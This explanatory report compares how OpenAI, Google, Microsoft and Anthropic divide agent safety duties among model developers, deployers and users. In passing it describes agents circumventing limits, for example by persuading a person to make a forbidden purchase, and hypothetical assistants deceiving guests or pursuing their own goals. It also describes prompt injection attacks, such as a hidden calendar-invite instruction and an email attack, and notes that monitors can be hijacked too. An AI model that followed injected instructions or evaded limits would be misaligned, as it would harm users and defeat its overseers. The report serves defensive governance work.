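# How AI Companies' Documents Divide Agent Safety Duties Among Model Developers, Deployers and Users

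## Who are the parties, and what counts as giving one of them a duty?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions with tools to reach a goal, with limited direct supervision. A system that reads a calendar, picks a meeting time, emails the guests and moves a conflicting appointment is an agent, while a chatbot that only suggests three possible times is not. Most current agents run on a large language model that one company trains and many others build on, so the firm that sells an agent often played no part in training its model. A third party, the customer, decides what to ask the agent to do.

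OpenAI, Google (with its research arm Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Anthropic all train models or sell access to them. Since 2023 they have set out who should take which precautions in white papers, security guidance and contracts. They use different words for the parties, and some of their sentences look like rules but don't bind anyone.

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper for OpenAI by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats it as a matter of degree. A system is more "agentic" the harder its goals, the more complex its surroundings, the better it copes with surprises and the less supervision it needs. On that view, precautions grow as a system becomes more agentic, and there is no threshold at which a chatbot becomes subject to a new set of duties. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent by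 how it works, as a model that directs its own processes and use of tools in a loop of planning, acting, checking the result and adjusting. Google's *Focus on Agents* identifies agents by their ability to take autonomous actions. The calendar system above fits all three descriptions, and the differences between them matter little for who does what.

### Three roles in one product

Shavit and colleagues use the example of a scheduling assistant to explain the three main parties. An outside firm builds the assistant on OpenAI's model through an API (an interface that lets one company's software call another's).

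- The **model developer** trains the model and so broadly sets what the agent is able and inclined to do. Here that is OpenAI, which trained GPT-4.
- The **system deployer**, or deployer for short, builds and operates the product around the model. The small firm designs the screen the customer sees, writes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any request) and supplies a template for the invitations.
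- The **user** starts a particular session and gives the agent its goal, in this case a customer with a meeting to arrange.

The guests who receive the invitations are third parties, and so is an outside company whose email service the agent uses. Shavit and colleagues also mention the compute provider, which runs the chips.

In real products, these roles usually overlap. In the same example, OpenAI also serves the model and connects it to tools, such as a place to run code, so OpenAI and the small firm share the role of deployer. If the firm fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the firm's own data, it may also take on some of the developer's responsibilities. If the firm's staff use the product to book their own meetings, the firm is also the user. Large companies combine roles too. Anthropic (2026) noted in a filing to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology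 (NIST) that it develops both models and products.

Several companies can share one role, which makes duties harder to assign than the three labels suggest. Shavit and colleagues say that how to divide a role among companies is an important question, but they leave it outside the scope of their paper. A duty on "the deployer" of the scheduling assistant therefore falls on two companies, one much larger than the other, with no rule for dividing it.

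The labels also don't settle how much responsibility each party should carry. Shavit and colleagues say in a footnote that they offer the three roles as a mental model and don't mean to prescribe an allocation. They give the example of an agent that makes medical diagnoses. In a hospital, more of the responsibility may fall on the user, who is a doctor. If a company sells the same agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool, more should perhaps fall on the company.

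### The words each company uses

Anthropic's terms come from *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Google's come from its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), a set of web pages on AI security that includes *Risks*. Microsoft's come from an online guide to its "shared responsibility model", a scheme taken from cloud computing that lists which security tasks the provider does and which the customer does.

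| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model | model developer | Anthropic, by name | model creator | AI provider, or "you" for a custom model |
| Builds and runs the product | system deployer | operator | model consumer | AI provider or "you", depending on the service |
| Starts the agent and sets its goal | user | user | user, outside the two-party scheme | "you" and your users |

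Google defines "model consumers" as those who use AI models to build products and applications, not as members of the public. In the example, the small firm is the model consumer, and the person arranging the meeting has no label. Google draws the line between model creators and model consumers slightly differently from page to page. *Risks* defines model creators as those who train or develop models, while Google's *SAIF Map* also includes those who fine-tune them, which could make the small firm both a creator and a consumer. Google also advises model consumers that store a model themselves to consider the same storage risks as a creator.

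Microsoft uses "you" rather than "customer" for two kinds of organisation. One that buys a finished Microsoft assistant is a user in OpenAI's terms, and one that builds its own application on Microsoft's cloud is a deployer. Microsoft distinguishes them by the type of service they have bought.

Anthropic assigns its labels by position in a conversation, whatever kind of entity holds that position. A single programmer who builds an app and then uses it is operator and user at once. When one copy of Claude hands work to other copies, the first copy counts as their operator or user, so the label can attach to a piece of software. That makes sense as a guide to whose instructions a model should follow, but it cannot serve as a list of who answers for what. Shavit and colleagues insist that the accountable party be a person, a company or another legal entity, and never an AI system alone. In its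 NIST filing Anthropic switches to "model developers" and "deployers", which is close to OpenAI's usage. (EU law also has a "deployer", with a different meaning.)

### Preventing harm, paying for it, and making prevention possible

Suppose a customer tells the scheduling assistant to clear Thursday afternoon, and it cancels a meeting with an important client, who takes offence and leaves. Perhaps the small firm should have included an approval step, where the agent must wait for a human to allow an action, or the customer should have looked at the calendar first. These are preventive duties, meaning expectations that a party takes a given step before harm occurs. Liability concerns who bears the cost of the lost client afterwards.

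Responsibility for taking a precaution is often separate from liability for a loss. A firm could operate for a year without an approval step and owe nobody anything because nothing went wrong. A contract could also make the customer liable for a loss even though only the firm could have added the step.

Shavit and colleagues propose that society first agree on baseline practices for developers, deployers and users, so that after an accident one could see which party had departed from them. They distinguish this baseline from the legal "standard of care", the conduct a court expects of a prudent party, but think it could provide a foundation for that standard. They also hold that at least one human or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it.

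Their example shows why the baseline has to come first. A user who lives outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model. The deployer could have blocked unapproved purchases, and the user could have declined to let an unreliable system spend money. The airline could also have required a human to confirm the sale. Each can blame the others, and in the worst case the blame falls on a party that could not reasonably have prevented the outcome.

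Approval steps add a complication, because they work only if two parties act. The "Agent User Control" entry in Google's *Controls* tells model consumers to ensure user approval for actions that change the user's data or act on the user's behalf. The deployer therefore builds the step, and the user gives the approval. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement in its own products, where a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Microsoft allows for this in more general terms, saying that an AI provider might offer a security control as an option for "you" to configure.

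Making a precaution possible is useful, and for some precautions it is all a company can do, since only the user knows whether the client matters. But it leaves the last step to someone else. If the user clicks "allow" without reading, the company has fully met its duty, but the meeting is still lost. Any count of duties must therefore record separately who performs a step and who only enables it.

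### How to read a sentence for its duty

Four features of a sentence decide how much of a duty it creates.

The grammatical subject of a sentence should identify the party with the duty, but sometimes no party is named. Microsoft writes that "a safety system must be built" to protect the AI platform, and says the same about applications. The wording is mandatory, but it doesn't identify who must build the system. Elsewhere Microsoft says that security responsibilities usually rest with whoever performs the task, and readers must work out who that is from the type of service. In Anthropic's constitution, the subject is very often Claude. A model cannot owe a duty in the sense that matters here, so "Claude should" is best read as a description of what Anthropic is trying to train Claude to do.

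The strength of a duty also depends on the verb. "Must" leaves no choice, "should" recommends, and "could" only raises a possibility. Shavit and colleagues use the two weaker verbs. They write that a deployer or user "should" assess whether an agent suits the task, while deployers "could be required" to make sure a user can always shut an agent down, which only suggests what some future rule might contain. Anthropic's wording is weaker still, because it says only that it will "encourage our customers to think carefully" about the tools and data they give an agent.

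Some phrasings leave it unclear whether a party has a duty. Google words its controls as commands ("Ensure user approval") but lists the parties under the heading "Who can implement", which strictly concerns ability. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025), a guide for Google's cloud customers, describes certain tools in a single sentence as both optional and ones that "you should implement". Both phrasings can fairly be read as firm recommendations with no penalty for not following them.

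When a sentence names more than one party, it matters whether all of them must perform the duty or only one. Shavit and colleagues say that "either the system deployer or the user" should assess the agent's suitability, so an assessment by one of them is enough. But this wording also lets each assume that the other has done it. The small firm may suppose that customers will try the assistant on unimportant meetings first, while the customers suppose that the firm tested it before selling it. Google says explicitly that all parties should apply its assurance and governance controls. For many specific risks, however, it lists creators and consumers with only a comma between them, which leaves unclear whether one party's effort would excuse the other's.

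Finally, a sentence with a clear subject and a strong verb may still bind nobody if nobody has agreed to the document it appears in. Contracts differ because the parties agree to them. According to Anthropic, operators must agree to its usage policies, and by accepting them they take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude within their platforms. Contracts can also bind the larger company. Curry and Beanish cite a data processing addendum that commits Google to handle customer data only as the agreement and the customer's instructions allow.

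### The documents and their purposes

The main documents, in order of date where they have one, are these:

- **2023.** The white paper by Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI. A research paper, which proposes practices and lists open questions about each.
- **August 2025.** Anthropic's framework for trustworthy agents, built on five principles. A statement of the company's own practice, which Anthropic dates and summarises in its later post.
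- **2025.** The Google Cloud paper by Curry and Beanish. Guidance to customers, under paired headings for what Google does and what the customer should consider.
- **January 2026.** Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*. A statement of the company's own practice, with Claude as its primary audience.
- **9 March 2026.** The NIST filing by Anthropic. Advice to a government agency, mixed with an account of the company's own practice.
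- **9 April 2026.** *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic. A statement of the company's own practice.
- **Undated.** The SAIF pages, with an extension on agents that was in place by 2025. Guidance, which Google intends for any organisation involved in creating AI models, products or features.
- **Undated.** The shared responsibility page by Microsoft. Guidance to customers.
- **Current versions.** The companies' usage policies and service terms. Contracts.

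The companies wrote these documents for different purposes, which limits what a comparison can show. Shavit and colleagues say that none of their practices covers protecting agents from hijacking by attackers, although they expect it to be a significant challenge. Google and Microsoft were writing mainly about security, so they discuss attackers throughout. This difference reflects the choice of topic, so it doesn't show that OpenAI thought hijacking was nobody's job. Similarly, a research paper may say "could" where a customer guide says "should" only because researchers and product teams write differently.

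Differences between documents can also come from their dates. In 2023 Shavit and colleagues were looking ahead to future systems, and by their account GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. In 2026 Anthropic was describing agents already on sale. Comparisons within a single document are safer. If a company writing for one audience gives the deployer a longer list of duties than the developer, neither genre nor date can explain the difference, although the choice of topic still might.

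## Whom did OpenAI's 2023 white paper ask to do what?

In the cheesecake example near the start of the December 2023 white paper by Shavit and colleagues, the user notices the plane ticket too late to get a refund. The developer, the deployer, the user or the airline could have prevented the loss. Shavit (2024) retold the story with a California roll and a $2,000 ticket in *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk about the paper. He said that when everybody could have done something differently, perhaps nobody in particular feels that it was up to them.

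"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" takes as a premise that at least one human entity should answer for every uncompensated direct harm. It bases this on the economic argument that society should assign accountability in the way that most efficiently makes harms rarer and less severe. The premise doesn't specify which party should answer, and several parties can answer for the same harm. The premise covers only direct harms. The paper separately discusses job losses, races to adopt unreliable agents and the simultaneous failure of many similar agents, and says these will probably need more than good practice by individual parties.

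Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount for bereaved travellers, and the airline argued in court that the chatbot was responsible for the mistake. The premise rules out that defence. The judge rejected it, and Shavit welcomed the outcome.

Shavit and colleagues propose seven practices to give courts, regulators and contracting firms a standard for judging conduct. The practices include two of the four remedies in the cheesecake story: the deployer's approval step and the user's judgement about whether to trust an agent with the task. They do not include the developer's remedy, a more reliable model, or the airline's check for human consent.

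### Testing, limits and approval

The white paper first asks "either the system deployer or the user" to test thoroughly whether an agent is suitable for its task. The test should cover the range of conditions in which the agent will work, unless the stakes are low and the product makes clear that it may fail.

Long tasks make this difficult because small error rates build up. If errors were independent, an agent that gets each step right 99 times in 100 would finish a fifty-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Shavit and colleagues therefore suggest that deployers test each subtask separately. They describe an early OpenAI customer that built a troubleshooting agent for Amazon's cloud on GPT-4 and wrote separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. Such tests don't show whether the agent can chain the steps together, and for that they know of few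 better methods than running the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use. Shavit suggested that users simply try the agent a couple of times on examples with known answers.

Developers' role in this practice is to run another kind of test, which measures how much harm a system could enable. The white paper says developers of the most advanced models "could" check whether a model would help with cyberattacks or personalised propaganda, and OpenAI had committed itself to such checks. But when the paper considers making harm testing compulsory, it names deployers, or developers acting on the deployers' behalf, as the ones who would do the testing.

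Some decisions, such as a large payment that nobody can reverse, may be too important to leave to an agent. The user approves these, and the deployer has to give the user enough context to understand them. A user who faces many requests has to answer each one quickly and may become a "rubber stamp". "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" also proposes prohibiting some actions altogether, such as controlling weapons. The developer could set such a limit in the model, the deployer could set it in the surrounding code, or the user could set it. Deployers can also make an agent stop periodically until a human has reviewed and reauthorised it. In his talk, Shavit was more definite and called this practice "more of a job" for the deployer.

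An agent may find a way around a fixed limit. For example, an agent that cannot make purchases could email someone and persuade them to make the purchase. Shavit and colleagues say deployers can reduce this risk by letting the agent contact the outside world only through channels they monitor.

### Default behaviour

Model developers come first only in the practice on default behaviour, which covers what an agent does when its instructions leave gaps. According to the white paper, developers "could" make accidental harm much less likely by shaping these defaults. Someone who wants help with a cake won't list all their preferences, so the agent needs common-sense assumptions, such as that users would rather it didn't spend their money. It could also default to the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. Either default would have given the cheesecake agent a reason not to buy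 the ticket.

Shavit and colleagues write that both developers and deployers "may be advised" to build agents that recognise when they are unsure what the user wants, and that ask. Developers can do this by training the model, and deployers by prompting it. But too many questions make a product tiresome to use and may draw out sensitive information.

Shavit placed responsibility for default behaviour "really on the model developer", with some shared by deployers because they write the prompts. He also warned against expecting too many defaults, since regulation or insurance might one day depend on whether developers had built them in.

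### Logs, monitors and identification

The deployer is responsible for making an agent's work legible, so that a person can follow what it did and why. Shavit and colleagues write that it "could be useful" for deployers to expose everything the agent receives from tools and other agents, and that it "may be particularly important" that they give the user a log of the agent's actions. A log slows an agent less than an approval step does, so it can cover more of the agent's actions. But the user sees a mistake only after the agent has made it, so the authors want actions taken without prior approval to be easier to reverse.

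The user's job is to read what the deployer provides. Agents built on language models can write out their reasoning step by step before acting, called a chain of thought. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* warns that nobody can fully rely on it yet. The written reasoning sometimes differs from how the model reached its answer, and an agent may produce thousands of words for each action, more than a user can keep up with.

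Automatic monitoring responds to that problem by using a second AI system to check the reasoning and actions of the first. According to the white paper, users or deployers "can" set one up. Shavit thought the deployer was better placed to do so because it has access to the reasoning, but he also liked an audience member's idea of letting users check the answers with another company's model. If the monitor uses the same model as the agent, the product may cost twice as much to run, and Shavit and colleagues fear that deployers competing on price will cut back on monitoring. An attack that takes control of the agent may also take control of a monitor that reads the same text.

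Attributability means that a victim can trace an agent back to whoever is running it. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" suggests giving each agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about the agent's user. Third parties "could demand" the identifier before a transaction involving money or private data. An airline could then refuse to sell a ticket to an agent without one.

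The white paper does not specify who would issue and check the identifiers. Shavit thought that attribution was "probably a system deployer thing", with the agent using a cryptographic key to prove its identity. Identifiers don't help people who never deal with the agent directly, such as the victims of a hacker who used an agent to develop an attack.

### Switching an agent off

Interruptibility, the ability to turn an agent off, is the last of the seven. Deployers "could be required" to let a user stop an agent at any time, completely or for one type of action, for example by withdrawing its access to financial accounts. Stopping halfway can cause problems. If an agent has invited two of five people to a meeting when the user stops it, those two need to hear that the meeting may not happen. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent prepare such a message in advance. Any other agents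 it has started should stop too. Developers or deployers may also need to design agents to put an orderly shutdown above any other goal, with possible exceptions such as an agent helping in a life-threatening emergency.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" names the deployer and the compute provider (the operator of the data centre or owner of the chips on which the agent runs) as back-ups when the user cannot or will not stop the agent. If either could have halted serious, continuing harm, it could bear some of the responsibility. To halt the harm, it would need to know roughly what agents it was running, which could threaten its customers' privacy. Shavit called the compute provider the "last line of defense". He also imagined that a developer might supply an agent for certain uses only if somebody could shut it down.

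The table gives the main party and verb for each practice in the white paper, and the party Shavit named in his talk.

| Practice | Main party and verb, 2023 | Part for others | Party named in the 2024 talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability testing | Deployer or user "should" assess | Developer "could" test for dangerous capabilities | Deployer or user |
| Limits and approval | Deployer "can" restrict the agent; user approves | Developer or user "could" also set limits | Deployer |
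| Default behaviour | Developer "could" shape it | Deployer "may be advised" to help | Developer, then deployer |
| Legibility and action logs | Deployer: "may be particularly important" to provide a log | User reads it | Deployer |
| Automatic monitoring | Deployer or user "can" set it up | None named | Deployer, possibly user |
| Attributability | Nobody named to issue identifiers | Third parties "could demand" them | Probably deployer |
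| Interruptibility | Deployer "could be required" to provide an off switch | User stops the agent; data-centre operator is a back-up | Deployer and user, then compute provider |

The deployer has a part in every row except attributability, and Shavit added the deployer to that row as well. The developer comes first in one row. The paper combines a named party with a plain "should" only for suitability testing, where it names two parties and requires only one of them to act.

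However, OpenAI shares the deployer's role in products such as the scheduling assistant, so it is responsible for some of the deployer's work. Shavit and colleagues give no rule for dividing that work.

### Questions the authors left open

Shavit and colleagues had no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability, and they did not want to push the discussion too far in any direction. As their example of the diagnostic agent suggests, the right split may depend on the setting. Each practice comes with a list of open questions, several of them about who should do what:

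- On testing, "at what point does a user's unintended usage of a system make them responsible" for the harm that results?
- On default behaviour, "how is responsibility allocated" between the deployer and a developer that may never have intended its model for that kind of agent?
- On shutdown, "In what settings is interruptibility users' responsibility, rather than model developers' or system deployers'?"

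The answers determine who would be at fault in an ordinary accident. Suppose the small firm sells its scheduling assistant for office meetings and a customer uses it to arrange hospital appointments. The first question is whether responsibility has passed to the customer, and "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" offers no test for deciding.

On the page where it published the paper by Shavit and colleagues, OpenAI offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on the effects of agents and how to make them safe. After the talk, a family doctor asked how users would have a say in what people expected of them. Shavit replied that he was not working on this himself. He expected norms to emerge gradually through court cases such as the one against Air Canada, but he didn't think leaving the matter to judges was a great approach. He hoped that professions like medicine would use their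 existing bodies to set out what they expect from a system.

### What the white paper set aside

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes no practices for training a model to be capable and to follow its user's goals. It argues that methods were changing too quickly and that researchers could not yet predict from training choices how a model would behave. A developer therefore could not guarantee a model's behaviour to the deployers and users who relied on it. The paper allows some exceptions, and a developer could guarantee, for example, that a model cannot reproduce a document the developer left out of the training data entirely.

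This is a good reason not to promise results, but a weaker reason to propose no practice at all, whatever interest OpenAI may have had in the omission. Suitability testing faces a similar difficulty, and Shavit and colleagues still say that someone should do it, though they concede that the field of agent testing has "more questions than answers". The exclusion is also incomplete, since training partly shapes a model's default behaviour. Shavit and colleagues ask which harms developers could reduce mainly through training, and what the best practices for that might be.

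The seven practices also leave out protection against hijacking, including prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Shavit mentioned this omission too, and said the list was not exhaustive. The white paper does bring up hijacking when discussing other practices, noting for instance that a detailed log may let a user notice that another agent is trying to manipulate theirs, but it gives no party the job of preventing it. It also says that all seven practices together would not fully control the risks of existing systems, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced ones.

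### OpenAI's guidance since 2025

OpenAI has since published guides for companies that build agents on its models and for companies that use its finished agents. The guides are advisory, and customers' binding duties are in OpenAI's contracts and policies. Because such guides are worded more firmly than research papers, which party they assign each practice to is more informative than how firmly they word it.

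OpenAI now assigns testing to the builder. Its *A practical guide to building agents*, written for product and engineering teams, advises them to set up evaluations before choosing a model, and to try the most capable model first as a standard for judging cheaper ones. OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) adds simulated attacks. In its worked example of an assistant for a private equity firm, the safeguards blocked all 33 test attacks, but OpenAI describes this as a quick scan and recommends at least 50 attempts for each type of weakness in a real product.

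In the same example, OpenAI ran an automatic tuning program for two filters on 16 test messages. The filter for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules, improved from catching three quarters of them to catching all of them. The filter for off-topic requests scored zero for accuracy in all five rounds, even though it reacted to some messages, according to the log. The test data may have been at fault, and in a real company the deployer would have to find out whether it was.

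Approval still needs both a deployer and a user, but OpenAI's guides differ on how often to ask. *Safety in building agents* tells builders to "always enable tool approvals" for tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside services, so that end users can confirm every operation, even reading data. OpenAI's guide for product teams reserves human oversight for sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, until the team has more confidence in the agent. This is closer to the white paper, which raises the concern that users may approve too many things too quickly. The person who steps in may also work for the deployer. In customer service, the agent hands a difficult case to the deployer's staff, while a coding agent hands control back to the user.

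Limits on an agent's actions often fall to the builder because of who runs the agent's tools. In the set-up that OpenAI describes for the private equity assistant, the model only names the tool to use, and the builder's own code then runs it, so the builder can refuse a request before anything happens. In the 2023 scheduling example, by contrast, OpenAI ran some of the tools itself.

The developer's part is easier to see in finished products. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* lists behaviours trained into its ChatGPT agent, including asking for confirmation before many real-world actions and refusing high-risk ones such as financial transfers. The white paper asked developers to shape default behaviours like these. Customers can change few of the safeguards in a ready-made agent, so OpenAI advises them to choose a well-designed one. It also advises them to decide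 which data and tools each agent may use and who maintains it.

The same guide gives users more to do than the white paper did. OpenAI says that after an agent finishes a task, employees should review its chain of thought to understand the steps it took, then check the output and its references. Shavit and colleagues had warned that such reasoning might create a false sense of security. OpenAI also recommends pairing new employees with experienced reviewers. This may help the new employees judge the output, but it cannot show whether the written reasoning matches what the model did.

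The purpose of identifying agents has changed. OpenAI advises organisations to keep a register of their agents, with an owner, purpose, risk level and test status for each. This helps a company know who is responsible for an agent internally, but it does not give an outsider, such as the airline, an identifier to check before doing business with the agent. Records of what an agent did may also be incomplete, because customers that require zero data retention have to turn off OpenAI's tracing or process the records in their own way.

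The OpenAI guide for product teams tells builders to limit how many times an agent may retry or act before a human takes over. It gives data-centre operators no back-up role in interrupting agents.

Duties to prevent hijacking have changed most, because OpenAI now assigns them to three parties and the white paper assigned them to none. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) lists the company's own measures, including training, automatic monitors, isolated environments for running code, and thousands of hours of testing by people who play the attacker. On some sensitive sites, OpenAI's agent pauses unless the user keeps the page open and watches. The document asks users to limit the agent's access to data, check each confirmation carefully, and watch the agent while it works on a bank's website. It also asks them to avoid broad instructions, such as telling the agent to review their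 emails and do whatever is necessary, which make it easier for hidden text to mislead the agent.

The remaining responsibility falls to builders. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 and that worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says filters usually miss such attacks because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie. It therefore recommends that systems limit the damage even when an attack succeeds, much as a company caps the refunds a customer service employee can give. OpenAI does this in ChatGPT with a check that detects when the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, then blocks the transfer or asks the user. It advises firms that build their own products to ask what controls a human employee would need in the same position, and to implement those.

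OpenAI now uses training, which the white paper set aside, as one of its defences. It reports that most of the attempts it knows of to steal information from ChatGPT conversations fail because safety training makes the agent refuse, but it gives no figures. It also tells builders to use GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini because these models resist prompt injection better, so deployers get some of the developer's safety work through their choice of model. OpenAI still does not guarantee how a model will behave, and it calls resistance to such attacks "a hard, open problem".

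## How do Google's documents divide the work?

Four months after OpenAI published its white paper, a large group of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind or elsewhere in Google, published a book-length study, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024). It defines such an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. It starts from the question of whose interests the assistant should serve, whereas Shavit and colleagues had asked who should take which precaution.

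Their account involves four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. The assistant has to respond appropriately to the competing claims and needs of the other three, so obeying only the user or only the developer is not enough. By this standard, the scheduling assistant would wrong the guests if it invented a family emergency to make them accept a time that suited the customer. It would fail the customer if it always proposed restaurants that paid its developer a commission. It could also put society's claims too far above the customer's by refusing to book any flight because flying harms the climate. If it pursued a goal of its own, such as keeping the customer in conversation, it could fail everyone.

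Gabriel and colleagues argue that an assistant should follow principles suited to the field it works in, instead of the user or the developer deciding the right balance. They see these principles, which include laws, norms and ethical standards, as best understood as the outcome of fair deliberation in society. This gives society a say over how assistants behave, but particular people still have to do practical work such as installing approval steps and reading logs.

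Gabriel and colleagues make recommendations for researchers, developers, policymakers and "public stakeholders". The need for research is clearest in testing, where they find that existing tests concentrate on the model alone and may miss how people use an assistant, how assistants affect one another and how they affect society as a whole. Developers, policymakers and the public share the work of setting up and supporting governance initiatives, which should develop industry best practice, allow public scrutiny and advance regulation. The list of groups includes users only as members of the public and omits deployers.

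The products of the time may partly explain this. Gabriel and colleagues name Meta AI and Google's Gemini models among the early assistants. The companies behind them both trained the model and ran the product, so "developer" could cover both jobs. Gabriel and colleagues also name OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for outside firms that build their own assistants. Those firms would have to decide for themselves whether advice to developers applied to them.

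### Three security principles

Google's security guidance is more specific about who should act. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) proposes three principles that "agentic product developers" should adopt. Here "developers" means the people who build the agent as a product, so in the scheduling example the principles apply to the small firm.

The first principle is that every agent must have well-defined human controllers. The product has to identify which people may instruct the agent and distinguish their instructions from everything else the agent reads. It should also require a human to confirm critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting a lot of data or authorising a large payment. The builder provides the identity checks and the confirmation prompt, and the user decides whether to approve the action. If a team shares an agent, the builder should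 also offer finer permissions so that one member does not accidentally trigger an action that affects another.

The deployer cannot fully meet this principle alone. Díaz and colleagues write that current language models do not rigorously separate a user's instructions from untrusted text in the same prompt. The small firm did not train the model and cannot repair this weakness, but it can mark the different kinds of text and block risky actions after the agent has read something suspicious.

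The builder is also mainly responsible for the second principle, limited powers. A research agent should not be able to change financial accounts, and a general-purpose agent should lose the ability to delete files while it helps with creative writing. Díaz and colleagues want these limits to match the agent's purpose and the user's current request and risk tolerance. Users must be able to inspect and withdraw any authority they have given. The builder therefore makes the limits enforceable, and the user has some influence over where they are set.

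The third principle is that people must be able to observe what an agent does and, where feasible, how it plans. The builder keeps secure logs of what the agent received, which tools it used, what it produced and, ideally, its intermediate reasoning. The builder also labels the available actions, for instance by whether they only read data or change something. Users should be able to see the agent's sources and intended actions, but Díaz and colleagues don't make them responsible for reviewing this information, as OpenAI's guide for business leaders does.

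Díaz and colleagues discuss the model developer's role when they describe Google's own defences, which have two layers. The first is a "policy engine", ordinary software outside the model that checks each action before the agent takes it. In their example, it blocks any purchase over $500 and may ask the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. The policy engine sets firm limits, but a simple rule cannot reliably distinguish an email that summarises a document for the user from an email that leaks it.

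The second layer uses AI models. During training, the developer shows the model many examples of attacks and teaches it to ignore or flag them. Smaller models check its inputs and outputs for signs of an attack, and a model can also predict whether a plan is likely to end badly. These methods handle context better than the first layer does, but new attacks can still get past them, so Díaz and colleagues don't rely on either layer alone.

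A firm that builds on someone else's model can run a policy engine and add smaller models as filters, but it usually cannot train the base model against attacks. The three principles include no corresponding request to the model developer, such as providing a minimum level of resistance to prompt injection. This matters little for Google's own products, because Google controls both the model and the application, but an outside firm has to accept whatever resistance the model has.

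The principles use the word "must", although Díaz and Olive (2025) call the framework "aspirational" in the abstract on Google's research site. For business customers, Google restates the principles as tasks for "you", the customer, who defines how much power an agent has and where it may use it, and divides up any job that becomes too complex for a human to oversee. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is a checklist that covers an agent's identity, its records and human control over it. Google disclaims any liability for losses from using the checklist.

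Google is itself the deployer of the agent in its Chrome browser, which can act on websites. Google writes that people trust Chrome to keep them safe by default and that it takes this responsibility seriously. It calls prompt injection through web content the main new threat to all browsers with agents, and uses both fixed rules and AI-based defences against it.

### The risk map

Google's Secure AI Framework includes a map of the risks in an AI system. The map divides the work of reducing them between model creators and model consumers, who build products with the creators' models. Google labels each risk by who is responsible for the controls that can reduce it, not by who caused it or would suffer from it. For example, an attacker can copy a model by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. The likely victim is the company that trained the original, but Google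 assigns this risk to model consumers because the control it lists is managing access to the application.

Google assigns four of the 15 risks on its general list to creators alone, five to consumers alone and six to both. It also lists 24 controls, with three assigned to creators alone, six to consumers alone and 11 to both. The other four apply to creators, and to consumers only if they store models themselves. In total, creators have a part in 10 risks and 18 controls, and consumers in 11 risks and between 17 and 21 controls. The loads are similar by count, but training a model to resist attacks may take far more work than publishing a policy for users.

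Google divides the work less evenly for agents. It names two risks and three controls on its page about agents, and two more risks on the general list closely concern agents.

| Entry | Type | Who can mitigate or implement it |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Risk | Model consumers |
| Sensitive data disclosure | Risk | Model creators and consumers |
| Prompt injection | Risk | Model creators and consumers |
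| Insecure integrated component, such as a faulty plugin | Risk | Model consumers |
| Agent user control | Control | Model consumers |
| Agent permissions | Control | Model consumers |
| Agent observability | Control | Model consumers |

Consumers alone have five of the seven entries, and creators alone have none.

Rogue actions are unintended actions by an agent, whether accidental or malicious. Google's example is an agent that emails private data to the wrong "Mike", and the plane ticket in OpenAI's cheesecake story would also qualify. Google attributes accidental rogue actions to mistakes in planning, reasoning or sensing the environment. The variability of language models may make these mistakes worse. These causes lie largely in the model, yet Google names only model consumers as able to mitigate the risk.

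A good argument for that choice is that the damage an agent can do grows with its tools and permissions, which the deployer chooses. For example, a deployer can keep an agent from emailing the wrong Mike by not giving it the ability to send email. Creators also help prevent many malicious actions, because Google assigns prompt injection to both parties and includes adversarial training among its controls.

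The argument is weaker for accidents. Google does not list training as a control for rogue actions. Apart from the general testing and governance it expects of everyone, it does not ask the creator for a model that makes fewer such mistakes or checks which Mike the user means. OpenAI's white paper named the developer first for this kind of default behaviour.

Google's pages also label risks inconsistently. One control for rogue actions is to block or clean up unsafe output before it reaches an application, and Google says both creators and consumers can implement it. By Google's own rule, the risk should carry both labels, but it carries only the consumers' label. Excessive handling of user data carries only the creators' label, although consumers can implement the control for it too. Because the two errors go in opposite directions, loose editing explains them better than a wish to favour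 one side.

Google's page on agents extends the general list and describes newer attacks, such as a calendar invitation with a hidden rule that opens the front door when the user says an unrelated word. The page also adds a new control, agent observability, which Google assigns to model consumers. Google left the label on rogue actions unchanged.

The map and the 2025 paper give deployers different advice on when an agent needs the user's approval. The map's control on user approval makes no exception for minor actions, so the scheduling assistant would need permission for every invitation. Díaz and colleagues reserve confirmation for critical or irreversible actions, and their example spending policy requires none for a $90 purchase.

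### From two parties to eight

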